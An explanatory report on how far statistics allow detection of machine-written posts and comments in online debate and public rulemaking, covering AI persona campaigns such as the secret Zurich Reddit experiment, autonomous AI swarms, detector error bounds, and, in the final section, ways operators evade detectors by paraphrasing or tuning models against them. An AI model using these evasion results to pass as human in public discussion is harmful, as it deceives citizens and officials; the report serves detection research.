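# Statistical limits on detecting machine-generated participation in public deliberation

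## What counts as machine participation, and what it means to detect it

Public deliberation is the process in which people argue over shared questions, form opinions and make them known to decision-makers. Much of it now happens in writing online. People post to followers and strangers on social platforms such as X and Facebook, and they discuss particular subjects at length on forums such as those of Reddit. Governments also invite written comments on rules they plan to adopt. In the United States, federal agencies collect these comments in a public file called the docket, and many agencies use Regulations.gov to do so. In all of these places, a reader usually knows the other participants only by a name and some text.

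*Machine participation* means contributions to a public discussion that are written by a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and presented as a person's own. It matters because people treat the number of voices as information. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, point out that citizens adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to believe, and that a crowd's judgement is worth more than an expert's only if its members judge independently. Officials also draw conclusions from the comments they receive. California state senator Christopher Cabaldon told Planning Magazine, in *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, that a comment used to take some effort, which showed that somebody cared, and that AI can reduce that effort to zero.

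In *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, Marcum and Paine (2026), former federal officials who read and answered public comments, note that US administrative law does not require agencies to consider how many comments arrive. The substance of the distinct arguments matters instead. Few dockets reach 100,000 comments, but those that do tend to draw press coverage for it.

### Kinds of participant

*Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* (2026) defines a social bot as software that mimics human behaviour on a social platform. Many bots are harmless, such as those that share news or answer customers' questions. A *simple automated account* is a bot that follows a script to repost, like posts or publish prewritten text. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) contrasts these accounts with newer ones that use a language model to write posts that suit the conversation.

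A *sockpuppet* is one of several accounts that the same person or organisation secretly runs. The term applies regardless of who writes the posts. Staff at a troll farm, a business that pays people to run fake identities, may type every post by hand.

A *persona* is an invented identity, with a name, a history and opinions, that a language model writes as. The best-known example comes from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post a view they hold and invite others to argue against it. Researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran accounts there, with a language model writing every comment. The accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The personas included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, as the forum's moderators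 recounted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

The next step up is a group of personas that runs itself. Schroeder and colleagues call this a malicious AI swarm and give five criteria: the agents keep lasting identities and memories, work towards shared aims while varying tone and content, adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond, need little human oversight, and can operate on several platforms. A later paper, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), describes four levels of automation. At the first, people use a model to draft, translate or vary their messages. At the second, many personas push aligned content under human direction. At the third, the agents themselves change messages and targets in response to engagement, and at the fourth they also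 revise the campaign's intermediate goals. Neither a set of fake accounts that repost central messages on a fixed schedule nor a person who manages twenty accounts with a chatbot's help counts as a swarm. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues report no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms conduct influence operations at scale, and they expect mixed teams of people and models to come first.

The *honest citizen* holds a view, asks a model to put it into words and sends the result under their own name. In *SB 1159* (2026), its analysis of a bill on AI and public comment, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed that such help may be especially valuable to people who face barriers to taking part, including people with disabilities.

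### Hard cases

If a real person approves a letter that a model wrote and sends it to an agency as their own, it counts as machine participation under the definition above. The term therefore does not imply fraud. The writing is still the sender's if a model only corrected the spelling, but not if a model composed the letter from a one-line request. Many real letters fall in between, with the sender supplying the points and rewriting half the sentences. Anyone who tests a detector has to decide how to classify these mixed letters, and the measured error rates depend on that decision.

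California's legislature drew the line differently in a bill signed on 30 September 2026. The final text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), excludes AI systems from the terms "person" and "member of the public" for purposes such as open meetings and rulemaking. People may still use AI for their own dealings with an agency, as long as the volume and frequency are roughly what an ordinary person would manage. Nobody may knowingly use AI to pretend that a human submitted something. So the legal question is whether the person took part, whoever wrote the words, and the text doesn't show that. The same letter is lawful if the signer approved it and a forgery if they never saw it. Some of the people named in disputed Californian comment campaigns say they never saw the letters sent in their names.

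Human review raises a different problem. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* called the Zurich accounts bots. *AI bots broke Reddit rules in controversial persuasion test* reports the researchers' objection that a human had checked and submitted every comment. They were right that the accounts did not run themselves, but the comments were still machine-written and the trauma counsellor was still an invented persona.

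The hardest case combines real people with central direction. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026), in *Puppets or partners?*, call it cyborg propaganda. A campaign's organisers issue one instruction through an app, and a model turns it into thousands of different posts, each in the style of a particular volunteer. The volunteers approve the posts and publish them from their own accounts. Unlike troll farms, where people write under fake identities, these campaigns publish synthetic text under real ones. The paper cites press reporting that one such product, LogiVote, has clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal.

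There are two views on whether this is manipulation. One is that it isn't, because the volunteers agree with what they post, can edit it, and gain a hearing that wealthier interests already buy. The other is that it is, because readers mistake one organiser's messages for the views of many independent citizens. Kunst and colleagues lean towards the second view. They would accept the first only if poorly funded groups could use the tools on equal terms, volunteers could see who was behind an instruction and could really rewrite the drafts, and organisers had to identify themselves. In their judgement, the commercial products meet none of these conditions. Part of their evidence is the vendors' own marketing, which is better evidence of what a product is for than of how people use it. The law is also unsettled. Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act requires disclosure of some AI-generated text on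 matters of public interest, but exempts text that has gone through human editorial review. Kunst and colleagues argue that a volunteer campaign could use this exception to avoid disclosure.

A crowd can also be faked without any machine-written text. Until September 2026, anyone submitting a comment with an attachment on Regulations.gov could enter the number of people it represented, and the site added whatever number they entered, up to 999,999, to the docket's public total. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, tried this on one docket and saw the count rise from 310 to over a million by the next day. On another docket, reporters cited 500,000 comments when the true figure was about 164,000. Analyzing the comments' wording would not have revealed the discrepancy, because the excess in the count did not correspond to any text.

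### Five targets

"Detecting machine participation" can mean at least five things. It can mean determining whether a language model wrote a particular *text*, whether an *account* is one person speaking for themselves, or whether several accounts form a *coordinated group* that one operator directs towards a common aim. It can also mean estimating the *machine share*, the fraction of accounts or texts in a discussion that are machine participation, or determining whether any of this had an *effect on opinion*, changing what people think or do.

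Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. For example, a perfect text detector would flag the posts from the volunteers with the campaign app, while a perfect test for fake accounts would clear all of their accounts. A perfect test for coordination would flag the group but would not show whether a model or human copywriters had written the posts.

*AI bots broke Reddit rules in controversial persuasion test* reports that Reddit's automatic systems shadowbanned 21 of the experiment's 34 accounts, hiding their posts from other users without notice. That is a fair success at detecting accounts, though 13 got through. But catching individual accounts does not show that a single team ran them all. Showing coordination takes separate evidence, usually that the accounts behave too much alike to be independent. This evidence can lead to errors in both directions, because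 genuine grassroots campaigns also come in sudden bursts, and a swarm that varies its timing and wording may not look coordinated.

Estimating the share of participants that are machines is a different task from identifying particular machine accounts. The accounts a platform has found give a minimum for that share, but they don't show how many it missed. A detector too unreliable to justify accusing anyone in particular may still be good enough to estimate the share, if the analyst knows its error rates.

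None of this establishes influence. Before the 2016 US election, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a large operation on Twitter, which investigators later found and studied in detail. Schroeder and colleagues report that one percent of users saw 70% of its content and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout, though they add that the operation also aimed to sow distrust. On r/ChangeMyView, users award a "delta" to a commenter who shifts their view, and the Zurich team could count the deltas its comments earned because it already knew which comments were its own. An outsider who sees minds changing on a forum doesn't know which comments are machine-generated.

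### Tests and their errors

Statisticians treat detection as a choice between a *null hypothesis*, the innocent explanation, and an *alternative*, the one the investigator is looking for. For a text, the null is that a person wrote it and the alternative is that a model did. For a group of accounts, the null is that they act independently. In a study of opinion, it is that opinion did not change. The detector gives the evidence a score and flags anything above a threshold.

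A detector can mistakenly flag a human item or miss a machine-generated one. Its *false positive rate* is the fraction of human items it flags. Its *true positive rate* is the fraction of machine-generated items it flags, so a detector with a true positive rate of 95% misses 5% of them. Lowering the threshold for flagging an item tends to raise both rates, so neither is very informative without the other.

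Researchers often compare detectors by *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require fixing a threshold. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random machine text higher than a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Two detectors with the same AUROC can differ greatly in how many machine texts they catch while flagging few human ones. For example, suppose one detector scores 90% of machine texts above every human text and cannot tell the other 10% from human writing. Its AUROC is 0.95, and it can catch 90% of machine texts without flagging any human ones. Suppose another scores 5% of human texts above every machine text and the rest below every machine text. Its AUROC is also 0.95, but it cannot catch any machine texts without also flagging 5% of human ones.

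AUROC measures how well a particular detector performs, while *total variation distance* measures how much the distributions of machine and human writing differ, and so limits every possible detector. Suppose 30% of machine-written comments and 10% of human comments open with the writer's occupation. The gap for that event is 0.2. Total variation distance is the largest such gap over all events, including complicated combinations of features that no reader would notice. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when the two kinds of writing can be separated completely.

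The limit follows because "the detector flags this item" is an event. Its probability is the true positive rate for machine items and the false positive rate for human items, so the difference between the two rates cannot exceed the total variation distance. If the distance is 0.2, no detector that flags 1% of human items can catch more than 21% of machine items. A detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% can exist only if the distance is at least 0.94.

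### The base rate

Suppose such a detector exists, and a platform runs it on 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1% are machines. The detector flags 9,500 of the 10,000 machines. It also flags 1% of the other 990,000 accounts, or 9,900 people. Just under half of the 19,400 flags are correct.

Nothing is wrong with the detector. People outnumber machines 99 to 1, so a small error rate among people produces as many flags as a high success rate among machines. The proportion of machines in the population, the *base rate*, matters as much as the detector's quality:

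| Accounts that are machines | Machines flagged | People flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |

When machines are rare, a detector's value depends mostly on how seldom it flags people by mistake. At a base rate of 1%, catching every machine would raise the proportion of flags that are correct only from 49% to 50%, while cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 91%.

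This calculation uses the machine share as its base rate, but the platform does not know that share in advance. It also cannot assume that the share of accounts flagged equals the machine share. In the example, the detector flags 1.94% of all accounts, nearly twice the true figure, and it would still flag 10,000 people on a platform with no machines at all.

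## Whether one text can show that a machine wrote it

Where machine participation is rare, the base-rate arithmetic requires a text detector to flag almost no human writing and still catch most of the machine-written texts. Whether any detector can do that from a single text depends on how different the two kinds of writing are, and on whether the difference shrinks as models improve.

### How detectors work

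One family of detectors scores text with a language model, which reads from left to right and gives a probability to every possible next *token*, a word or part of a word. The detector runs the finished text through a *reference model* and averages the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. Machine-written text tends to score high because models mostly pick tokens to which other models also give high probability, while people more often pick less probable ones. A refinement called DetectGPT compares the text with slightly altered copies of itself. Machine text tends to sit near a local peak of probability, so almost any alteration makes it less likely, and human text shows this pattern less. These detectors need no training, but they work best when the investigator has the model that wrote the text, and an operator has no reason to disclose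 which model that was.

*Trained classifiers* learn to tell human writing from machine writing using labelled examples. In 2019 OpenAI made one by taking RoBERTa, a network already trained on a large body of text, and training it further to separate human writing from the output of OpenAI's language model GPT-2. Commercial detectors such as Pangram also work this way. Trained classifiers may fail when a new language model writes in ways that their training examples did not cover.

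Detectors can disagree sharply about the same texts, so one may catch a machine-written text that another misses. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues ran a dozen detectors on news passages of about 300 tokens, some written by humans and some by the model Llama 2 13B. At a false positive rate of 1%, a simple likelihood threshold caught 99% of the machine passages and OpenAI's larger classifier caught 65%. A threshold on entropy, which measures how uncertain the reference model is at each step, caught none.

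*Style representations* come from research on authorship. A neural network is trained to turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts by the same author have similar lists, whatever their topic. An investigator can then check whether a disputed text is closer to known machine writing or to the supposed author's earlier work. A simpler version measures features such as word length, punctuation and emoji use.

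Casual readers miss many signs that a machine wrote a text, but Russell and colleagues reported in 2025 that people who often use ChatGPT for writing are accurate judges. The newest method is to show the text to a frontier model, one of the most capable available, and ask who wrote it. Until recently this method had a poor reputation. The literary magazine Granta was widely mocked when it asked the chatbot Claude about a disputed prize story in May 2026.

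### The impossibility argument

The best-known argument that detection must get harder comes from Sadasivan and colleagues. It runs as follows:

1. Human writing and machine writing are two probability distributions over all possible texts.
2. A detector gives every text a score and flags those above a threshold.
3. The total variation distance between the two distributions limits how well any detector can separate them.
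4. More advanced models, when they imitate human writing, bring that distance down.
5. Therefore detection becomes less reliable as models advance.

The first three steps are definitions and a theorem. The fourth is a claim about the world, and the conclusion needs it.

The first step doesn't specify whose writing is being compared. The human distribution can cover everyone who writes English or only the regulars of one forum. The machine distribution can cover a chatbot's ordinary output or the output of a model trained to mimic those regulars. The distance between the two distributions depends on these choices, so it makes little sense to ask how far apart human and machine writing are in general.

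To derive the theorem, write t for the total variation distance, x for the false positive rate and y for the true positive rate. The gap between the two rates cannot exceed t, which gives the first bound:

y ≤ x + t

A rate also cannot exceed 1. As the threshold moves, x and y trace out a curve, and AUROC is the area under it. That area cannot be larger than the area under the ceiling:

AUROC ≤ ∫₀¹ min(x + t, 1) dx = (1 − t)²/2 + t(1 − t) + t = 1/2 + t − t²/2

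The result is easy to check with a drawing. The ceiling starts at height t, climbs at 45 degrees and reaches 1 when x is 1 − t. The part of the unit square above it is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − t, so the area under the ceiling is 1 − (1 − t)²/2, which is the same expression.

| Total variation distance | Highest possible AUROC | Most machine texts caught at a 1% false positive rate |
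|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.680 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

At a distance of 0.1, a detector is close to useless on single texts. If 1% of a million comments are machine-written, the best possible detector with a 1% false positive rate would catch at most 1,100 of the 10,000 machine-written comments and would wrongly flag 9,900 human ones.

Sadasivan and colleagues also show that no tighter bound holds without further assumptions. For any human distribution, they construct a machine that reaches the bound. With probability t, this machine writes something that no human ever would. Otherwise it writes the rarer human texts exactly as often as people do, and it never writes the most common ones. Real models need not behave like this, so the best AUROC for them may be lower. It can't be much lower when t is small, because some detector always achieves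 a gap of t between its true and false positive rates, which is enough for an AUROC of at least 1/2 + t/2. When t is 0.1, the best detector's AUROC must lie between 0.55 and 0.595.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues raised a technical objection in 2023. Models choose their tokens with a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short number, the seed, into a stream that looks random. The seeds allow only a limited set of outputs, and a person would almost never write exactly one of them. Strictly speaking, the distance is therefore close to 1 and the theorem rules out nothing. The reply from Sadasivan and colleagues is that a detector could exploit this only by working out the seed, which no program can do in a reasonable time if the generator is a good one. For detectors that run in a reasonable time, they prove the same bound with a negligible correction. (A watermark escapes the problem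 by giving the detector a key.)

The bound also matters for fairness. If a model writes like one particular group of people, a detector must either miss much of the model's output or wrongly flag many members of that group. A low false positive rate across all human writers can hide a high rate within the group, because the group may be a small part of the total.

### Whether better models write more like people

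Sadasivan and colleagues call the fourth step intuitive, concede that it is hard to test, and offer two experiments. In the first, they invented a toy language with texts three tokens long, so that they could calculate the distance exactly, and found that larger networks came closer to the toy language. In the second, they compared four sizes of GPT-2 with the web text that GPT-2 was built to imitate. Real texts are too varied for a direct estimate, so they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared the sequences of groups. The estimated distance fell as the model grew.

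This is weak support. Sorting tokens into five groups discards most of the differences between two texts and can only lower the measured distance, so the estimates are lower bounds, which can fall even when the true distance does not. GPT-2 was also trained only to continue web text. Companies now train their chat models further to be helpful and polite, which could make the models' writing less like what people write online even as the models become more capable.

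Any working detector gives a minimum for the distance, which is at least the detector's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. In a test with equal numbers of human and machine texts, that difference is 2a − 1, where a is the detector's accuracy. An accuracy of 85% therefore implies a distance of at least 0.7, apart from sampling error. Testing detectors cannot give a maximum, because a better detector might exist.

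Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, ran such a test on social media posts. They had nine open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, write one-sentence replies in the style of individual users on X and Reddit's r/politics forum, and of clusters of similar accounts on Bluesky. They then trained a classifier on equal numbers of human and machine replies. When the prompt only described the user's or cluster's interests and style, the classifier's accuracy was at least 85% for every model on every platform.

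The researchers next tried to make the replies harder to detect. Adding ten examples of the user's earlier posts lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding relevant older posts by the same user lowered it by another 2 to 10. The description of the user had made almost no difference. Fine-tuning, or further training on the users' own posts, made some models harder to detect and others easier. Finally, the researchers generated 20 candidates for each reply and kept the one that a second classifier was most likely to mistake for human. Even then, the main classifier was right 70–80% of the time, so the distance is at least 0.4 to 0.6.

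Two findings suggest that better models do not automatically write more like humans. Llama 3.1 70B was no harder to detect than models about a tenth of its size, and models given extra training to follow instructions were generally easier to detect than the versions without it. Pagan and colleagues suggest that this training leaves regular habits of style. The most persistent signs of machine writing were emotional tone and, after optimisation, average word length.

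They also found a trade-off between passing as human and matching what the real user had said. They scored how similar each machine reply was in content to the user's own, with 1 meaning the same. Choosing the candidate closest in meaning gave a median similarity of 0.51 on Bluesky, while choosing the one most likely to pass as human gave 0.32. The two methods rarely picked the same reply. This matters to social scientists who want to simulate real people, but it is less clear that it would hamper an operator, who needs replies that push a chosen message and doesn't care what a particular user would have said.

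The experiment made detection easier in some ways than it would be in practice. The classifier was trained on output from the same models in the same set-up, which an investigator facing an unknown operator would not have. The models were told to write one sentence and the real users were not, so the classifier may have relied partly on reply length. Most importantly, the models were small and old. Eight of the nine had 4 to 8 billion parameters, and all were far less capable than the best models of 2026. The results show that weak models left clear traces in single sentences, but they are not evidence of what traces the best current models would leave.

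Even for the weak models, the traces would not justify accusing anyone. Suppose the classifier correctly identifies 75% of human replies and 75% of machine replies. Among a million replies of which 1% are machine-written, it would flag 7,500 machine replies and 247,500 human ones, so about 3% of the flagged replies would be machine-written.

Human judges do worse than classifiers on this kind of material. Pagan and colleagues contrast their results with *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), in which Bouleimen and colleagues found that whole discussions written by language models could pass as human. The two results are compatible because people read for plausibility, while a classifier can detect small shifts in tone and word length that no reader would notice. Text that fools human readers may therefore still be detectable by a classifier.

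### Frontier models as judges

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 24 November 2026) gives far stronger evidence that AI text can be detected. The researchers gave models a single document and a fixed prompt, with no web access and no samples to compare. The prompt asked the model to judge separately who had supplied the ideas and who had written the prose. For each judgement, the model had to list its evidence with quotations and then estimate AI's share. The researchers counted a share of at least 0.5 as a verdict of AI. The main test used 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets of essays, news, fiction, peer reviews, and web and academic text.

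Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each identified 97% of the documents that were entirely machine-written. Of 9,687 English documents written by people, Gemini wrongly labelled one as machine-written and Pangram labelled none. The distance between human and machine writing in this collection is therefore at least about 0.97.

Errors this rare nearly remove the base-rate problem. A detector with a true false positive rate of 0.03% would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of making no mistakes on 9,687 documents, so 0.03% is a cautious figure for Pangram. Among a million such documents, 1% of them machine-written, it would flag 9,700 machine documents and about 300 human ones, so 97% of its flags would be right. The collection includes 657 essays by learners of English, and Liang and colleagues showed in 2023 that earlier detectors were biased against this group.

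The study also shows that one detector's failure does not mean machine texts are indistinguishable from human ones. The researchers gave 72 models released since July 2024 the same sample of 860 documents. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, classified the prose correctly 55% of the time, averaged over the four combinations of human and AI ideas and prose. GPT-5.2, from late 2025, was correct 75% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, was correct 94% of the time.

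Public benchmarks can leak into a model's training data, so Desai and colleagues also tried newer material. On 200 stories from after the training cutoffs of the two models they tested, accuracy was at most 3.4 percentage points lower than on the older fiction. They also tested models on 1,000 news articles published on 10 and 11 November 2026, of which Pangram labelled 812 human and 188 AI. Four frontier models flagged between 0.5% and 5% of the articles labelled human, and Gemini 4 Carbon caught only 78% of those labelled AI. Nobody knows who wrote these articles, so some of the disagreements may be Pangram's mistakes. (One of the paper's authors works for Pangram Labs.) Still, a false positive rate of even 0.5% is about fifty times what Carbon achieved on the benchmarks. If 1% of texts were machine-written, that rate and a 78% catch rate would make about 61% of flags correct.

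Mixed authorship is harder to detect. When a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote, rewrote or polished the prose, the best detection models recognised AI prose in 81–83% of cases. Part of the shortfall arises because the datasets count any text that has passed through a model as AI prose, and the lightest edits in one of them change about 2% of the words. But this category also includes letters from citizens who honestly used a model to express their own views, so a detector that did better here would catch more machine participation without finding any more deception.

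For public deliberation, the biggest gap in such benchmarks is the shortage of texts that imitate a particular person. Most of the machine texts come from models asked to write or rework an essay or a story. One of the 24 datasets, however, contains imitations of real authors. Lee, who assembled it for the research group Epoch AI in July 2026, found that detectors sometimes miss these imitations.

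Desai and colleagues provide other evidence that frontier models can imitate individuals. They had Claude Opus 5.5 write Reddit comments in the style of 565 accounts, giving it only the username and the forum, and then asked the same model who had written them. For 74 of the 166 accounts that it rated as familiar and could identify from real comments, the model attributed at least one imitation to the target. This test measured whether the model attributed imitations to the right person, not whether a detector would flag them as machine-written. Running Pangram and the frontier models on comments like these, with real comments by the same users for comparison, would test the fourth step of the impossibility argument much more directly than the GPT-2 experiment did.

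Current evidence doesn't support that step as a general law. Models have improved greatly since GPT-2, yet the best detectors still separate their ordinary long-form writing from human writing almost perfectly. One reason may be that each company's models have recognisable habits. Opus 5.5 identified the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A narrower version of the step remains plausible, in which the distance shrinks when a capable model has good examples of the people it is imitating and an operator selects the most convincing results. Pagan and colleagues saw some such shrinkage even with small models.

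### Why short posts are the hardest case

The frontier-model study's error rates for telling humans from machines apply mainly to texts much longer than a typical social media post. Its documents averaged 751 words, and only one of its 24 datasets, which supplies about 5% of the documents, lists Reddit among its sources. The study also reports that Claude Fable 5.2 named the user behind 69% of Reddit comments by very active accounts, but that test was about identifying human authors, not detecting machine-written text.

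In principle, shortening a text never makes it easier to classify. A detector given the full text can ignore everything after the first sentence, so the best detector for the full text is at least as good as the best one for that sentence alone. In the theorem's terms, cutting the end of a text either reduces the total variation distance or leaves it unchanged.

Machine text is harder to distinguish from human text when the sample is short. Suppose the two differ only in how often they use a certain phrase, which appears in 6% of a model's sentences and 3% of human sentences, independently from one sentence to the next. For a single sentence, the total variation distance between them is 0.03, so a detector with a 1% false positive rate can catch at most 4% of machine-written sentences. A text of 40 sentences, or roughly 750 words, contains the phrase at least twice 70% of the time if the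 model wrote it and 34% of the time if a person did. The distance is then 0.36. Text from real models has many such patterns, so a detector can identify it almost perfectly from several hundred words but only poorly from a dozen.

Some short posts carry no evidence of whether a person or a machine wrote them. Thousands of people have replied to a post with "I completely agree" or "source?", and a model can produce the same words. If people and machines write a given reply equally often, its text cannot help any detector distinguish between them.

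Measurements on related tasks fit this account. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 could name the author of 14% of human-written stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000 words, and they note that earlier work on AI detection also found short texts harder. Detectors caught 97% of long documents with almost no false alarms but were only 70–80% accurate on single sentences, although these figures come from two studies that also differ in their models, their detectors and how much effort went into making the machine text pass as human.

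An agency that receives letters of several hundred words can therefore learn a good deal about whether a machine wrote each one, as long as the senders have not changed the model's ordinary style. But a platform usually cannot justify a verdict on a one-line reply, however good its detector is.

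## How much many texts from one account reveal, and what evasion changes

A platform that cannot judge a one-line reply often has hundreds of other posts by the same account. If each post provides a little evidence, all of them together may provide enough. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) answer the impossibility argument this way. They accept the bound for single texts, but argue that an investigator with enough texts from one source can tell a machine from a person unless the two write exactly alike.

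### How weak evidence adds up

Write δ for the total variation distance between single machine texts and single human texts. By definition, there is some event that is more likely by δ for a machine text than for a human one. Suppose that a fraction p of human texts and p + δ of machine texts show it. Take n texts from an account, count how many show it, and call the account a machine if the fraction is above the halfway point, p + δ/2. If the texts are independent, the chance of either kind of mistake is at most exp(−nδ²/2). The total variation distance between whole sets of n texts is therefore at least

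1 − 2 exp(−nδ²/2)

which approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows.

This formula depends on n only through nδ², so the number of texts needed grows as 1/δ². Up to a constant, that means 100 texts when δ is 0.1 and 10,000 when δ is 0.01. For a detector that must catch 95% of machine accounts while flagging 1% of human ones, the constant is about 4 in the worst case. Chakraborty and colleagues present 1/δ² as the number of texts required, but their proof shows only that this many are enough.

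They also ran an experiment on news and encyclopedia passages, with the machine versions written by GPT-2. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it judged two passages from the same kind of source instead of one. If the classifier's scores are roughly bell-shaped, doubling the evidence would raise the AUROC only to about 0.81. The pairing probably helped in some other way too, perhaps by giving the classifier more examples to learn from.

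### Why far fewer texts may be enough

The number of texts needed depends on how the two distributions differ, as well as on how far apart they are. The quantity that captures this is the squared Hellinger distance,

H² = Σ (√h(x) − √m(x))²

where h(x) and m(x) are the probabilities that a person and a machine write the text x, and the sum runs over all possible texts. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, set out two standard facts about it. The number of texts needed is 1/H², up to a constant, and H² always lies between δ² and 2δ. So the number can be as high as about 1/δ² or as low as about 1/δ.

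The table shows this for cases where human and machine texts differ in a single feature. The last column gives the number of texts needed to catch 95% of machine accounts with a false positive rate of at most 1%.

| Machine texts with the feature | Human texts with the feature | δ | 1/H² | Texts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 0.1 | 100 | about 400 |
| 50.5% | 49.5% | 0.01 | 10,000 | about 39,000 |
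| 6% | 3% | 0.03 | 186 | about 750 |
| 10% | none | 0.1 | 10 | 29 |
| 1% | none | 0.01 | 100 | 299 |

A phrase that no person ever writes reveals a machine after relatively few texts, even if it appears in only 1% of the machine's output. Establishing a slight preference for a common feature takes far more texts. Telltale phrases are also the traces an operator is most likely to notice and remove, so a careful operator's texts are probably closer to the worst case for detection.

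The error rates in the table are too high where machines are rare. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) shows that how many more texts are needed at a low base rate depends on whether machines or people leave the telltale trace. Suppose 1% of accounts are machines and the investigator wants the overall error rate to be at most a tenth of the machines' share. If machines use some phrase in 10% of their texts and people never use it, 22 texts are enough, however rare machines are. If instead people make some slip in 10% of their texts and machines never make it, the investigator has to infer a machine from the absence of slips. That takes 66 texts, and the number keeps rising as machines become rarer.

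### What the calculation assumes

The theorem assumes that an account's posts are independent draws from one of two known distributions, but real posts share topics, respond to one another and repeat phrases. In the extreme case, a hundred copies of one slogan provide no more evidence of who worded it than a single copy. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their result to groups of related texts and found that detection requires more texts when the groups are larger or the texts within them are more closely related.

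A bigger difficulty is that the human distribution averages over everybody, while a human account's posts all come from one person. One phrase in the table appears in 6% of machine texts and 3% of human texts. Some people will use it in 6% of their own posts. A test based on 750 posts would flag 95% of these people, and a test based on more posts would flag an even larger share. To avoid this, the investigator has to ask whether *any* plausible person writes like this account. The test then depends on the distance from the machine to the most similar human writer, which is smaller than the distance to the average one.

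Many accounts never post enough texts for the theorem to help. The Zurich team's accounts on r/ChangeMyView averaged about 52 comments each in four months. With 52 texts, even an ideal detector reaches the error rates in the table only if δ is at least 0.27 in the worst case, or 0.06 in the best case. An account that posts once a week takes a year to produce that many. An operator can reset the count by replacing an account after a few weeks, unless the platform can link the two.

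A style-based detector can still work after an account switches to a different model. In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026) gave a detector 100 example texts from one model and tested it on finding another model's Reddit comments. It scored an AUROC of 0.75–0.91, compared with 0.81–0.92 when the examples came from the model that wrote the comments. They measured AUROC only over false positive rates of at most 1%, with 0.5 still meaning guessing. All three models in this test had been trained to follow instructions, which may be why their styles had so much in common.

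The best detector in the theorem also uses the exact probability of each text under both distributions, while a real one may have been built without access to the operator's model. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, found that the commercial detectors GPTZero and Pangram often classified text from *base models*, which have not been trained to follow instructions, as human. They concluded that such detectors pick up traces of that training more than anything common to all machine text. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, simulated a fairly sophisticated operator by generating 505,159 social media posts on 11 controversial topics. Detectors could identify the posts when the researchers assumed access to the models that generated them, but did far worse on posts from a fine-tuned model that the operator kept private.

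More text cannot make up for this lack of knowledge. If a detector gives a private model's posts the same average score as people's posts, averaging over a thousand posts will not separate them. If it scores the model's posts as more human than people's, averaging over many posts increases its confidence in the wrong answer.

### What evasion achieves

Simple rewriting often backfires. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) found that no detector's AUROC fell when a small model lightly rewrote ChatGPT's answers to sound more casual. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) found that plain paraphrasing makes text look more machine-like. The likely reason is that the rewriting model adds its own stylistic patterns to the text.

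The effect of rewriting on detection varies with the rewriter and the detector. In tests by Rivera Soto and colleagues, paraphrasing by GPT-4o-mini lowered the AUROC of Fast-DetectGPT, a quicker version of DetectGPT, from 0.71 to 0.59, while a purpose-built paraphraser raised it to 0.81. *ARB* (2026) cites an experiment in which trained classifiers lost 12–13 percentage points of accuracy on ChatGPT answers that had been translated, summarized or paraphrased.

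Tuning the generating model against a detector is more effective. Rivera Soto and colleagues tuned three small models against Fast-DetectGPT, and its AUROC on the models' Reddit comments fell from 0.65 to 0.35, worse than guessing. The AUROC of Binoculars, which scores a text by how two language models predict it, fell from 0.66 to 0.34, although they had not tuned the models against it. The style-based detector's AUROC fell only from 0.97 to 0.96, and it was also 0.96 when they tuned the models against that detector.

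The comparison favours the style-based detector, which had 100 examples of each model's untuned writing while the other two detectors had none. But a control detector that had the same 100 examples and compared meaning instead of style scored only 0.66, so the examples alone do not explain the result. Rivera Soto and colleagues think the models' style survived the tuning because there is no general human style to move towards, only the styles of individuals, and the tuning gave the models no particular person to imitate.

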